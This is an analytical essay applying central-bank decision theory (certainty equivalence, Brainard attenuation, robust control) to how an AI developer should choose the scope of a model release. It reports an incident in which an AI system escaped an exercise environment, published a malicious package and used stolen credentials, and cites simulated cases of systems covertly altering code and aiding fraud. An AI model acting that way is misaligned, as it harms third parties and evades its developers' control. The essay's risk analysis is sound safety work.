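# Should AI developers act on their best estimate of alignment or guard against its being wrong?

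## The release decision and three ways to make it

An artificial intelligence system is aligned to the extent that it acts as its developer and its users intend, including when nobody is checking. A company that has finished training a system must decide whether to release it, and how widely, before it knows how well aligned the system is. Even months of testing leave this uncertain, because people will use the system in ways that no test covered. The company therefore has to rely on an estimate of how the system will behave, which may be wrong. It can act on that estimate, or it can choose an option whose results will be tolerable even if the estimate is wrong. Economists who study central banks have argued about the same choice since the 1960s, and most of the precise terms for it come from them.

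Release is a matter of degree. In November 2026, Anthropic offered a single system under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A developer therefore chooses a scope, which is how much of the possible release goes ahead, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Some developers choose a scope at or near 0. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a more capable internal system, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra system because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Such decisions also depend on what malicious users might do, but the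 problem considered here is only the harm a system does by its own misaligned action.

A system does not have to be perfectly aligned to be worth using. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that people hand their savings to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' skill makes up for it. The release decision depends on how often the system commits a serious misaligned action, meaning an act in real use that is bad enough to cancel the good the system does elsewhere. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues give examples of similar acts in simulated high-stakes work, where leading systems covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened downstream.

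### What a developer knows beforehand

Nobody can observe that rate before release, so developers estimate it from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the threat of sabotage by a system using experience with earlier systems, the incentives that training created, and alignment tests before deployment. An April update by Anthropic (2026) also considers how people deploy and use the system. The developer uses such evidence to form a behaviour model, meaning a probability model of how the system will act once released.

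Applying each kind of evidence to the new system in real use requires an assumption. The record of earlier systems is informative if the new one resembles them. Training incentives show which behaviour earned reward, but the system may have learned something else that earned the same reward. Test results apply if the tests resemble the work the system will do.

That last assumption failed in 2026. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its systems broke into real computers during cybersecurity exercises. The systems were told they had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the exercises had left a connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen machines installed it, and the system used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic's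 audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic then built such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer systems did so in roughly 30%. These rates apply to one contrived situation, and the usual cyber safeguards were absent in the original incidents. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Estimating a rate for a whole release would require knowing how often real work resembles the replica. Nobody knows this, so a developer has to make the release decision without a measured rate for deployment. Anthropic describes building tests that represent behaviour in deployment as an open research problem.

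### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

A developer can be uncertain about the rate in three ways, which call for different treatment. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, distinguishes them. Under *risk*, the decision-maker does not know the outcome but knows its probability. Under *ambiguity*, the decision-maker has several probability models and does not know how much weight to give each. Under *misspecification*, the model's probabilities are flawed in ways the decision-maker does not know.

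A thought experiment in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) shows why risk and ambiguity are different. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the first urn whether they were betting on red or black.

No assignment of probabilities fits those two preferences. Someone who avoids the unknown urn both when betting on red and when betting on black acts as if each color had a less than one-half chance of being drawn from it, but the two chances must add up to one. (Someone who thought every mixture from 0 to 100 red balls equally likely would put the chance of red at one half and would not care which urn to use.) Yet the people with these preferences were not confused; several were leading decision theorists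 who understood the conflict and kept their preferences. Ellsberg's explanation was that people facing ambiguity act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they do not actually expect it.

Neither urn illustrates misspecification, but the unknown urn would if it also contained green balls while everyone calculated with only red and black, or if someone changed its contents between the practice draws and the draw that pays. Carefully studying all 101 mixtures of red and black would not help in either case, because none of them describes the true situation.

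All three conditions occur in release decisions. If the developer knew that the system would take a serious misaligned action on exactly 1% of tasks, but not which ones, it would face risk and could calculate the expected harm as an insurer does. More often it has several models of the system's behaviour and no agreed way to weight them. One might be based on test results taken at face value, another on the record of earlier systems, and a third on the assumption that the system behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts the company's rating of misalignment risk as "low" but describes the method behind such ratings this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." The phrase is a critic's, but it is right that no formula turns the evidence into weights. The incidents with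 Claude Mythos 5 suggest misspecification, since the testers had not considered the situation that proved decisive.

### One decision under three rules

Take a developer with a large stock of tasks it could hand to a new system. Each task the system handles brings a benefit of 1. A serious misaligned action costs 50, and the system takes one on a fraction p of its tasks. If the developer releases at scope x, the expected payoff per available task is

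V(x, p) = x(1 − 50p).

Full release (x = 1) thus brings a benefit of 1 minus an expected harm of 50p, while no release brings 0. The break-even rate is therefore p = 2%. The developer's best estimate of p is 1%, but it thinks anything from 0 to 5% is possible. These numbers are invented, and chosen so that the arithmetic is easy and the rules can lead to different decisions. In this simple case, a behaviour model is just a value of p.

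**The best-estimate rule** tells the developer to choose whatever would be best if the central estimate were exactly true. Writing p₀ for that estimate, the developer picks the scope x that gives

max V(x, p₀).

At 1%, full release has an expected value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and any smaller scope has proportionally less, so the developer releases fully. The decision would be the same if the range were 0.9% to 1.1% or 0 to 40% instead of 0 to 5%, because the rule uses only the central estimate. Actual developers do seem to treat uncertainty as a reason in itself. Anthropic, citing its August 2026 risk report, said it moved its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Under the best-estimate rule, that uncertainty would matter only if the central estimate changed too.

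**The Bayesian rule** uses the whole range. The developer gives each possible rate pᵢ a probability πᵢ and picks the scope with the best average result:

max Σ πᵢ V(x, pᵢ).

The Bayesian rule is to maximise expected payoff, which economists usually write as minimising expected loss. Since the payoff falls linearly as the rate p rises, only the average rate matters. Suppose the developer puts 90% on a rate of 1% and 10% on a rate of 5%. The average is 1.4%, full release has an expected payoff of 0.3, and the developer goes ahead. With 60% on the lower rate and 40% on the higher, the average is 2.6%, the expected payoff is -0.3, and the developer holds back. The decision changes when the probability of the 5% rate reaches 25%. In all these cases, 1% is the most likely rate. If the developer's "best estimate" were the average rather than the most likely rate, the best-estimate and Bayesian rules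 would agree. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and it holds only under particular conditions.

**The robust rule** does without the probabilities. The developer draws up a set P of rates it wants to be safe against, finds the worst result each scope could have over that set, and picks the scope whose worst result is least bad:

max over x of [ min over p in P of V(x, p) ].

If P runs from 0 to 5%, the worst case for any release is 5%, where the payoff is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 for full release and −0.75 for half release. Releasing nothing has a payoff of 0 at any rate, so the developer refuses to release, however improbable 5% is, because it is in the set. If further evidence lowered the top of the range to 1.9%, the worst payoff from full release would be 0.05, and a developer following the robust rule would release everything. This sensitivity to the edge of the set is a known weakness.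 Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, a 2009 Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago article, notes that in most economic applications decision-makers construct the set themselves, and that changing it often changes the recommendation. A robust decision built for rates up to 5% also carries no guarantee if the rate is 8%.

Refusing to release forgoes a gain of 0.5 per task if the true rate is 1%, while releasing loses 1.5 per task if it is 5%. Hansen and Sargent similarly argue that considering only best guesses can overlook adverse possibilities, while considering only bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

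### The rule that usually goes missing

Most critics of robustness are defending the Bayesian rule, which arguments about caution often mistakenly leave out by considering only the best estimate and the worst case. Someone who objects that a 5% rate is far-fetched and should not dictate the decision usually means that the 5% rate should count in proportion to its probability, not that the developer should act as if the rate were 1%. Showing that the best-estimate rule is reckless does not answer this objection.

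The main disagreement is over whether the developer can come up with probabilities that deserve this much trust. Hansen and Sargent observe that the standard Bayesian formula imposes full confidence in both the models and the weights on them. Confidence in the models is easy to justify for the urns, where the balls are red or black and there are 100 of them. It is harder to justify for a new AI system, because a developer can hardly assign a probability to a form of behaviour that nobody has thought of. A Bayesian can answer that the developer has to act anyway, and that its decision depends on the weights whether or not it states them. The numerical case gives this answer some support, since a Bayesian developer would refuse to release the system if it put more than a quarter of the probability on 5% and the rest on 1%. It is therefore fair to ask whether a developer that refuses believes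 those probabilities. Hansen and Sargent would say that it need not, since they treat worst-case probabilities as a way to find a robust decision, not as anyone's confident belief.

Ellsberg proposed a rule that falls between these positions. It scores each option by a weighted average of its payoff under the best estimate and its worst payoff over the set, where the weight on the best estimate expresses confidence in it. For full release the two payoffs are 0.5 and −1.5, so the developer releases if its confidence exceeds three quarters. This matches the threshold in the Bayesian calculation above because, when only one direction of error hurts, extra fear of 5% and extra probability on 5% have the same effect. A single refusal to release therefore does not reveal which rule a developer was following. With the urns the two effects differ, because a person betting on red fears too few red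 balls and a person betting on black fears too many.

### Why the theory comes from central banks

A central bank setting an interest rate is in much the same position as the developer. It has to act on a model of the economy that its own staff know is inaccurate. Barlevy calls the models used to guide monetary policy "at best crude simplifications" and adds that the data available at the time of decision are limited. The effect of the decision is also uncertain. In 1967, William Brainard worked out how a policymaker who can put probabilities on that effect should act to minimize expected loss. Later economists, including Hansen and Sargent, studied cases where the probabilities are unavailable or untrustworthy. They borrowed from engineering and from the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 had defended the worst-case rule as reasonable when no prior distribution exists or is known.

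Central banks also cannot avoid the problem by waiting until they know more, since leaving the interest rate alone has consequences too. Hansen and Sargent treat this as a second trade-off, alongside the one between best guesses and bad outcomes, because waiting brings information but can do enough harm to make it prudent to act at least partly now. In the numerical case, the payoff of 0 for no release assumes that delay does no harm. If delay caused a loss of 0.2 per available task, say because people went without a useful medical tool, full release would break even against refusal at a rate of 2.4% instead of 2%. The robust rule would still lead to refusal, because a loss of 0.2 is smaller than a loss of 1.5.

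## When acting on the best estimate is optimal

Under certain conditions the best-estimate rule and the Bayesian rule always pick the same action. Economists proved this in the 1950s because they needed a simpler way to plan production. A team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, working on military research contracts, was trying to work out how much a Pittsburgh paint factory should produce each month without knowing how much paint it would sell. As Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, the data for a full probability distribution of future sales were hard to get, and calculating with one would have strained the computers of the time. Herbert Simon, a member of the team, proved in 1956 that if costs rise with the square of the distance from the ideal level, managers need only expected sales, which they can put into the calculation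 as though that number were certain. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, extended the result.

A one-period case is enough to show why it holds. Suppose a shock of size y is about to push inflation above its target, and each unit of a central bank's action x pulls inflation back down by a. A further disturbance e, which the bank cannot foresee, averages zero and has variance s². Inflation then misses the target by y + e − ax. If the loss is the square of the miss, the expected loss is

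E[(y + e − ax)²] = (y − ax)² + s².

The bank's action does not affect s², so the bank can only minimise the first part, which it does by setting x = y/a. With y = 1 and a = 1, it acts with strength 1. Raising s from 0 to 3 adds 9 to its expected loss but does not change its best action.

Acting slightly more strongly changes the loss at a rate of −2a(y + e − ax), which is linear in e. The average of a linear function is its value at the average, so the spread of e doesn't affect the best action. In other decisions too, only the mean of the unknown quantity matters if the marginal effect of doing more is linear in that quantity.

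### The version with many periods

Central banks and factories make the same decision repeatedly, and each action affects the next period. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, state the conditions under which acting on the best estimate is still optimal. The payoff in each period must be quadratic. Next period's conditions must be a linear function of present conditions, the action and a random shock. The shocks must follow a bell curve with mean zero, and the action must not affect their spread. The decision-maker can then work out the best actions as if all future outside conditions were known, and afterward replace those known values with forecasts.

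An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, checks this numerically. A gap g between the economy and its target evolves as

gₜ₊₁ = 0.9gₜ + uₜ + σεₜ₊₁,

where u is the action, ε is a random shock and σ is the size of the noise. Each period costs g² + u², and costs one period later count for 95% as much. The best action works out at about −0.52 times the current gap, and it stays there as σ goes from 0 to 3. The expected cost of the noise, meanwhile, rises from 0 to about 250. The decision-maker would pay a good deal for a calmer world but would not act differently in it.

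The theorem has two limits. Theil's result covers only the first period's action, since the decision-maker will choose later actions in light of what has happened by then. Hansen and Sargent point out that Simon and Theil's decision-maker knows everything about the model except how the random shocks will turn out; someone who fears that the model itself is wrong can no longer rely on its plain forecasts.

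### When the effect of acting is uncertain

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* notes that policymakers in academic studies often act as if they were certain, because the studies assume they face only one particular form of uncertainty. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered another form, in which the policymaker does not know how strongly the action will work.

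In the one-period case, let a now be uncertain, with mean ā and variance σ², and leave out e for the moment. The expected loss becomes

E[(y − ax)²] = (y − āx)² + σ²x².

The second term now contains x. Acting more strongly brings inflation closer to target on average, but it also multiplies the bank's uncertainty about the result. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2ā(y − āx) + 2σ²x = 0, and therefore

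x = āy / (ā² + σ²).

With ā = 1, σ = 0.5 and y = 1, the response falls from 1 to 0.8. If a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, a response of 1 leaves inflation either 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, for a loss of 0.25 either way. A response of 0.8 leaves it either 0.6 too high or 0.2 too low, for losses of 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The bank accepts inflation that is 0.2 too high on average because the outcome varies less.

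Economists call this the attenuation principle. It means doing less, but x stays above zero however large σ becomes. Putting e back, as a disturbance unrelated to a, adds s² to the loss but leaves the response at 0.8.

The principle is also less general than its name suggests. In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) stresses that it depends on what the policymaker is uncertain about, and cites later work in which uncertainty calls for a stronger response. This can happen when a and e move together. If their covariance is c, the best response is (āy + c)/(ā² + σ²), which is 1.12 for c = 0.4 and the numbers above. The action then tends to work best when the unforeseen disturbance is worst, so doing slightly more helps insure against it.

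### The mean, not the most likely rate

The release decision passes this test because the gain from a little more scope, 1 − 50p, is linear in the unknown rate p. The Bayesian rule therefore depends only on the mean of p.

That makes it important what "best estimate" refers to. Suppose the developer thinks the system is one of two types. With probability 90% it is the better type, which takes a serious misaligned action on 0.5% of tasks. With probability 10% it is a worse type, whose rate is 5.5%. The mean rate is

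0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%,

but the most likely rate, or mode, is 0.5%. Full release has a payoff of 0.75 with the better type and −1.75 with the worse. The average is 0.5, exactly what the developer would expect if it knew the rate to be 1%. Plugging in the mode would give 0.75, which is too high.

Here the developer would release the system whether it used the mode or the mean, but the two lead to the same decision only by luck. If the worse type had a probability of 35%, the mode would still be 0.5%, but the mean would be 2.25% and the expected payoff −0.125. A smaller chance of much more frequent misbehavior has the same effect. With a 5% chance that the system misbehaves on 40% of tasks, the mean is about 2.5%, and a developer that looked only at the mode would release a system it should hold back.

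The theorem justifies acting on a best estimate only if that estimate is the mean. Theil sets all uncertain elements "equal to their mean values", and Simon's version likewise uses expectations. Economists can often ignore the difference between the mean and the mode, or most likely value, because the two are the same for a bell curve. But a misalignment rate cannot fall below zero and can lie far above the developer's central guess, so its distribution will often have a long upper tail that pulls the mean above the mode. A developer that finds nothing wrong in testing and concludes that the rate is probably close to zero may be right about the mode, but it would still need to estimate the mean to apply the theorem.

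### When the payoff bends

The linear payoff is a convenience, and there are realistic reasons why it might fail. One is bankruptcy. Suppose the developer itself can lose at most 1 per task, because beyond that point it goes under and other people bear the rest. If it knew the rate to be 2.25%, it would hold back, since it would expect to lose 0.125. But if it faces a 65% chance of the better type and a 35% chance of the worse, which has the same mean, its own expected payoff is

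0.65 × 0.75 − 0.35 × 1 ≈ 0.14.

The developer now prefers to release, although the expected result for everyone together is still −0.125. Uncertainty has made the developer more willing to release because it keeps the gains from good outcomes but bears only part of the losses from bad ones.

Harm that compounds pushes the other way. People may be able to contain a few serious incidents but not a great many at once. Let h = 50px be the harm as counted so far, and suppose that the true cost is h + h². If the rate were certainly 1%, the payoff would be 0.5x − 0.25x², and full release would be best. Now go back to the two types with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The mean rate is still 1%, but the average of h² is more than three times as large, because the worse type contributes so much to it. The expected payoff becomes

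0.5x − 0.8125x².

The best scope falls from 1 to about 0.31. Full release would lose 0.31 per task on average, while the smaller release would gain about 0.08.

Brainard's mechanism applies to this release decision. The payoff is quadratic, as the theorem requires, but the developer's decision multiplies the unknown quantity, so uncertainty about total harm grows with the scope of the release. A developer that acted on the mean alone would release everything, one that followed the robust rule with a range from 0 to 5% would still refuse to release, and a Bayesian developer would go ahead with a third of the release.

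Wider release may also change the rate. It brings in users and tasks less like the tests, so the developer may know the rate fairly well for a small group of customers but hardly at all for the general public. In Brainard's problem the uncertainty about a is the same at every strength of action, but here it could rise with x, which would be another reason to stop short of full release.

### When release cannot be undone

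Acting on the best estimate can still be optimal when the decision-maker expects to learn more later, as in Theil's setting, where they adjust their next decision to what they have learned. The rule can fail when a decision made now removes later options. For example, a developer that publishes a system's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, cannot get them back. If it instead serves the system from its own computers, it can withdraw the system later, although harm already done may be permanent.

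Environmental economists worked out this case for projects such as clearing a forest. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares two ways of valuing a decision to wait. In the first, the planner waits, learns the true benefits, and then picks the better option. In the second, the planner replaces the uncertain benefits with their expected values and picks the better option on that basis. Writing B(0) and B(1) for the later benefits without and with development, the difference between the two values is

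E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]},

which can never be negative. Choosing after the facts are in is at least as good as choosing on the average. The second method therefore undervalues waiting whenever the facts might change the choice. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used it anyway. The result does not depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose the developer can release the system irrevocably today, or hold it for one period and find out which type it is. With the 90% and 10% probabilities, releasing today gains an average of 0.5 per task in each period. A developer that waits gains nothing in the first period, then releases the system only if it is the better type, for an average of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 per period. With two later periods, releasing today is still better, with a total gain of 1.5 against 1.35 for waiting. With three, waiting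 is slightly better, and with ten it gains 6.75 against 5.5. A developer following the best-estimate rule would release today however many periods there were, because it would treat the rate as a known 1%, in which case waiting only loses one period's gain.

This result requires that release be irrevocable and that waiting reveal the system's type. If the developer could withdraw the system without loss after learning its type, it would do best to release immediately and collect the first 0.5 as well. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. Sometimes only real use can resolve it, and then a small release may be worth more than either a full release or none. If an irrevocable release to a tenth of the possible tasks were enough to reveal the type, it would bring 6.6 over the eleven periods,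 against 5.5 for releasing everything at once. That would be gradualism rather than caution in the terms of *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, where caution means a smaller total response.

How much the value of waiting matters in practice is less clear. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica where it justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A developer could likewise find that its estimate of the costs and benefits of release matters more than the option to wait. The chapter also points out that delay in climate policy can itself cause irreversible damage.

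### What speaks for the rule

The Carnegie team wanted a method that ordinary managers could use. Klein reports that setting up the calculation took three hours with a desk calculator, and the monthly update took five minutes. The team compared the rule with six years of the factory's actual decisions and concluded that the rule would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. Even managers who overestimated the relevant costs by 100%, or underestimated them by half, would have ended up only 11% worse off than with the correct figures.

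In Brainard's problem, too, a policymaker with a fairly reliable instrument loses little by using the simpler rule, which ignores uncertainty. Ignoring it raises the expected loss by a quarter when σ = 0.5, from 0.20 to 0.25, but by only 1% when σ = 0.1. Errors matter more in release decisions, because the payoff in the running example has no flat stretch around the best choice. A developer that releases fully on an estimate of 1% loses 0.1 per task if the true rate is 2.2%, but 1.75 if it is 5.5%.

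The two-step method also lets different people do each step. Those who estimate the misalignment rate do not need to know how much harm a misaligned action does, and those who weigh harms against benefits do not need to know how the estimate was made. Outsiders can check each number separately and see which one they disagree with.

This separation also protects against pessimism that nobody has chosen. Suppose a testing team estimates the mean rate at 1%, and four reviewers in turn each raise the figure by a fifth to be safe. The chief executive sees 2.07%, which is above the break-even rate of 2%, and the company shelves a system whose expected payoff at the team's estimate was 0.5. If the company wants to be more careful, it can openly count a serious misaligned action as a loss of 80 instead of 50, which lowers the break-even rate to 1.25%. Everyone can then see and dispute that choice.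 In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims similarly worries that informal decision procedures may imply beliefs that "would be firmly rejected if they were made explicit".

But the rule is only simple to apply if the mean is easy to find. The paint factory could estimate expected sales by averaging past sales, without considering the rest of the distribution, which was the rule's main appeal. A developer has no such record for a system it has not yet released. In the two-type case, the worse type accounts for 0.55 of the 1 percentage point in the mean, even though the developer is 90% sure that it does not have that type. The developer therefore has to decide how probable the worse type is before it can calculate its best estimate, and raising that probability from 10% to 30% lowers the expected payoff of full release from 0.5 to 0.

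## How a robust rule is built

A developer can apply Wald's worst-case rule even if it cannot say whether the worse type of system has a probability of 10% or 30%. With the two types above, full release counts as a loss of 1.75 per task, and the developer refuses to release even if everyone at the company puts the chance of the worse type below 5%.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less drastic rule, which economists call maxmin expected utility. The developer chooses a range of probabilities it finds defensible and judges each decision by its lowest expected payoff across that range. If the worse type has probability w, full release has an expected payoff of 0.75 − 2.5w. With a range of 5% to 25%, the lowest expected payoff is 0.125, so the developer releases, but with a range of 5% to 40% it is −0.25, so the developer holds back. This is the Bayesian rule if the range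 is a single number and Wald's rule if it runs from 0 to 100%.

Hansen and Sargent explain that Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken the independence axiom of expected utility, which implies that someone who likes two bets equally should like a coin toss between them just as much. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the person to prefer the coin toss, as someone betting on Ellsberg's unknown urn might. A person who chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin wins with a probability of exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. A release decision offers no such hedge, since holding the system back gains nothing if the system turns out to be bad.

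### An opponent under restraint

Under maxmin expected utility, the developer still assumes that one of the two types describes the system. Hansen and Sargent wanted protection against models that nobody has written down. They start from the model the developer trusts most, called the approximating model, and imagine a game in which the developer chooses a scope. An opponent sees the choice and replaces the approximating model with the model under which that scope performs worst.

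An unrestrained opponent would make the system misbehave on every task, so Hansen and Sargent restrain the opponent by relative entropy. Write f for the approximating model and g for the opponent's model, each of which gives a probability to every outcome s. The relative entropy of g with respect to f is

R(g, f) = Σ g(s) ln[g(s) / f(s)].

R is zero when the models f and g are identical and grows as they differ more. The logarithm measures how strongly outcome s counts as evidence for g over f, so R is the average evidence that one observation would supply if g were true, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the rate of serious misaligned action is 1% under f and 2% under g, R is about 0.0039 nats per task. A rise from 0.1% to 1.1% gives a larger R, about 0.016 nats, because incidents become eleven times as frequent and observers would notice the change sooner. A rise from 5%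 to 6% gives only about 0.001 nats.

In the **constraint form**, the opponent may use any model within a radius η of f. Writing u for the payoff and E_g(u) for its average under g, the developer solves

max over x of [ min over g with R(g, f) ≤ η of E_g(u) ].

This is maxmin expected utility with a set of a particular shape. In the **penalty form**, the opponent may use any model but pays θ for every nat:

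max over x of [ min over g of { E_g(u) + θR(g, f) } ].

The opponent minimizes the total in the inner brackets, so the added term discourages distant models. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) interprets θ as how much the decision-maker trusts f. He notes that researchers mostly use the penalty form in applications because the mathematics is easier. Choosing θ or η is a separate problem.

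Both forms belong to the family of variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini described and named in 2006. In this family, the opponent incurs some convex penalty c(g) for using model g. The penalty form sets c(g) = θR, and the constraint form sets c(g) to zero inside the set and infinity outside it.

### Finding the worst-case model

To work out the opponent's best reply in the penalty form, hold the scope fixed and minimise

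Σ g(s)u(s) + θ Σ g(s) ln[g(s)/f(s)]

subject to the probabilities g(s) adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each g(s) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the adding-up condition, gives

u(s) + θ ln[g(s)/f(s)] + θ + λ = 0.

Since θ and λ are the same for every outcome, g(s) must be proportional to f(s)exp(−u(s)/θ). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up:

g*(s) = f(s)exp(−u(s)/θ) / Σ f(s′)exp(−u(s′)/θ).

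Hansen and Sargent call this exponential tilting. The opponent keeps the approximating model but shifts probability toward the outcomes the developer likes least. They quote a description of it as a statistical version of Murphy's law. Putting g* back into the objective leaves

−θ ln Σ f(s)exp(−u(s)/θ),

so the developer doesn't have to search through alternative models at all. It needs only its own approximating model, its payoffs and θ.

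### The release decision with a penalty

The running example needs one further assumption here, about how scope affects the stakes. Copies of a system tend to behave alike, so suppose that each task recurs at many customers and that the system does the same thing wherever it meets that task. Scope is then the share of customers who have the system. For each task, the developer gets x if the system behaves well and x − 50x if it takes a serious misaligned action. The expected payoff is still x(1 − 50p), and the penalised payoff is

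x − θ ln(1 − p + p·exp(50x/θ)), with p = 1%.

The opponent's worst-case rate is

q = p·exp(50x/θ) / (1 − p + p·exp(50x/θ)).

The rate the opponent chooses rises with the scope of the release, because a wider release gives the opponent more to gain from each increase. With θ = 30, the opponent raises the rate from 1% to only 1.2% when the scope is 0.1, but to 5.1% under full release.

A little more scope changes the penalised payoff by 1 − 50q per unit. The developer therefore keeps expanding while q is below 2%, the break-even rate, and stops when q gets there. At that point

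exp(50x/θ) = (0.02/0.98) × (0.99/0.01) ≈ 2.02,

which gives x ≈ 0.0141θ, or full release if that number is above 1. With θ = 30, the best scope is about 0.42. Its penalised payoff is 0.12, against 0 for no release and −0.26 for full release.

| θ | Best scope | Worst-case rate at that scope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 2% |
| 30 | 0.42 | 2% |
| 71 | 1 | 2% |
| 200 | 1 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.05% |

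As θ grows without limit, exp(50x/θ) approaches 1 + 50x/θ, and the penalised payoff approaches x − 50px, the ordinary expected payoff at the central estimate. A developer with infinite θ therefore follows the best-estimate rule. In this example, any θ above about 71 leads to the same decision as that rule.

The worst-case rate of 2% comes from the payoffs and is not the developer's cautious estimate of the system. If the loss from a misaligned action were 80 instead of 50, the break-even rate and the worst-case rate at the best scope would both fall to 1.25%, although the system would be no safer. With θ = 30, the best scope would also fall, from 0.42 to 0.08.

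Hansen and Sargent also reverse the order of moves, so that the opponent commits to a model and the developer then chooses its best response. Under fairly general conditions, the value of the game stays the same. The robust decision is therefore also optimal for a Bayesian who believes the worst-case model, which is some reassurance for anyone who thinks every sensible decision should have a Bayesian justification. The reassurance is weak for the release decision, because a Bayesian who believed the rate was 2% would expect no gain from any scope and so would have no reason to prefer 0.42 to 0.1 or 1.

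Tilting also can't raise a probability that starts at zero, because it works by multiplying probabilities. It protects against wrong frequencies for the outcomes the developer has listed, but not against a kind of harm the developer left out. Suppose the developer adds a disaster with a loss of 1,000 that happens on one task in a million. This lowers the ordinary expected payoff of full release by only 0.001, yet with θ = 30 the best scope falls from 0.42 to about 0.17, because the opponent would now respond to full release by making the disaster nearly certain. So a developer using the penalty form has to think hard about which rare events to include in the approximating model.

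### Why a fixed limit gives all or nothing

In the constraint form, the opponent does the most harm with the highest rate in the set, and that rate is the same whether the scope is 0.1 or 1. The developer therefore releases everything or nothing, as it did with a simple range of rates. The developer switches from full release to none at a radius of about 0.0039 nats, the distance from 1% to 2%. A radius of 0.002 allows rates up to about 1.7%, and full release still earns 0.15 in the worst case. A radius of 0.005 allows rates up to just over 2.1%, and the developer releases nothing. The earlier range of 0 to 5% corresponds to a radius of 0.041, about ten times the switching point.

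Hansen and Sargent's slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (LPH and TJS, 2016) trace the difference to what stays fixed. The constraint form fixes a set of models that does not depend on the plan, while the penalty form fixes a penalty rate. For any one plan the two are interchangeable, because some penalty rate would make the opponent stop exactly at the edge of the set. For a set that ends at 2%, that rate is about 7 at a scope of 0.1 and 71 at full release. Keeping the set fixed therefore means raising the penalty rate as the release widens.

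The all-or-nothing result also depends on the straight-line payoff. If harm compounds as in the previous section, with a loss of h + h², a developer guarding against rates of up to 1.5% would choose a scope of about 0.22.

A developer that uses a fixed range of plausible rates should therefore expect a yes-or-no answer unless its payoffs are nonlinear. For a developer that considers large errors possible but less plausible than small ones, the penalty form is a closer match, and the answer can fall between yes and no.

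### The same choices as a risk-averse developer

The penalised payoff, −θ ln Σ f(s)exp(−u(s)/θ), ranks decisions in the same order as

Σ f(s)[−exp(−u(s)/θ)],

because taking a logarithm does not change the order. But this second expression is ordinary expected utility. It describes someone who trusts the approximating model completely and has exponential utility, one of the standard ways to represent risk aversion. Hansen and Sargent point this out themselves, and control engineers have long used the criterion under the name "risk-sensitive". A developer that stops at a scope of 0.42 may doubt the estimate of 1%, or it may accept the estimate and dislike gambles. Its choice of scope cannot reveal which.

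Economists have argued over the same ambiguity in financial markets. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* recounts that Tallarini could resolve two puzzles about asset returns only by giving investors a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 or 75, depending on how he modelled consumption. Lucas was sceptical of numbers that high. In 2009, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent answered that much of what looks like extreme risk aversion could be investors' doubt about the model.

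The release decision gives their answer some support. If a full release covers a million independent tasks and the developer knows the rate to be exactly 1%, the total payoff will be about 500,000, and chance will rarely move it by more than 15,000. Yet a developer with exponential utility and θ = 30 would accept a loss of up to 260,000 to avoid the release. It is hard to believe that anyone is this averse to known odds. A developer who suspects that the rate might be 3% on all million tasks has a much more ordinary reason to hold back, because an error in the rate does not average out across tasks.

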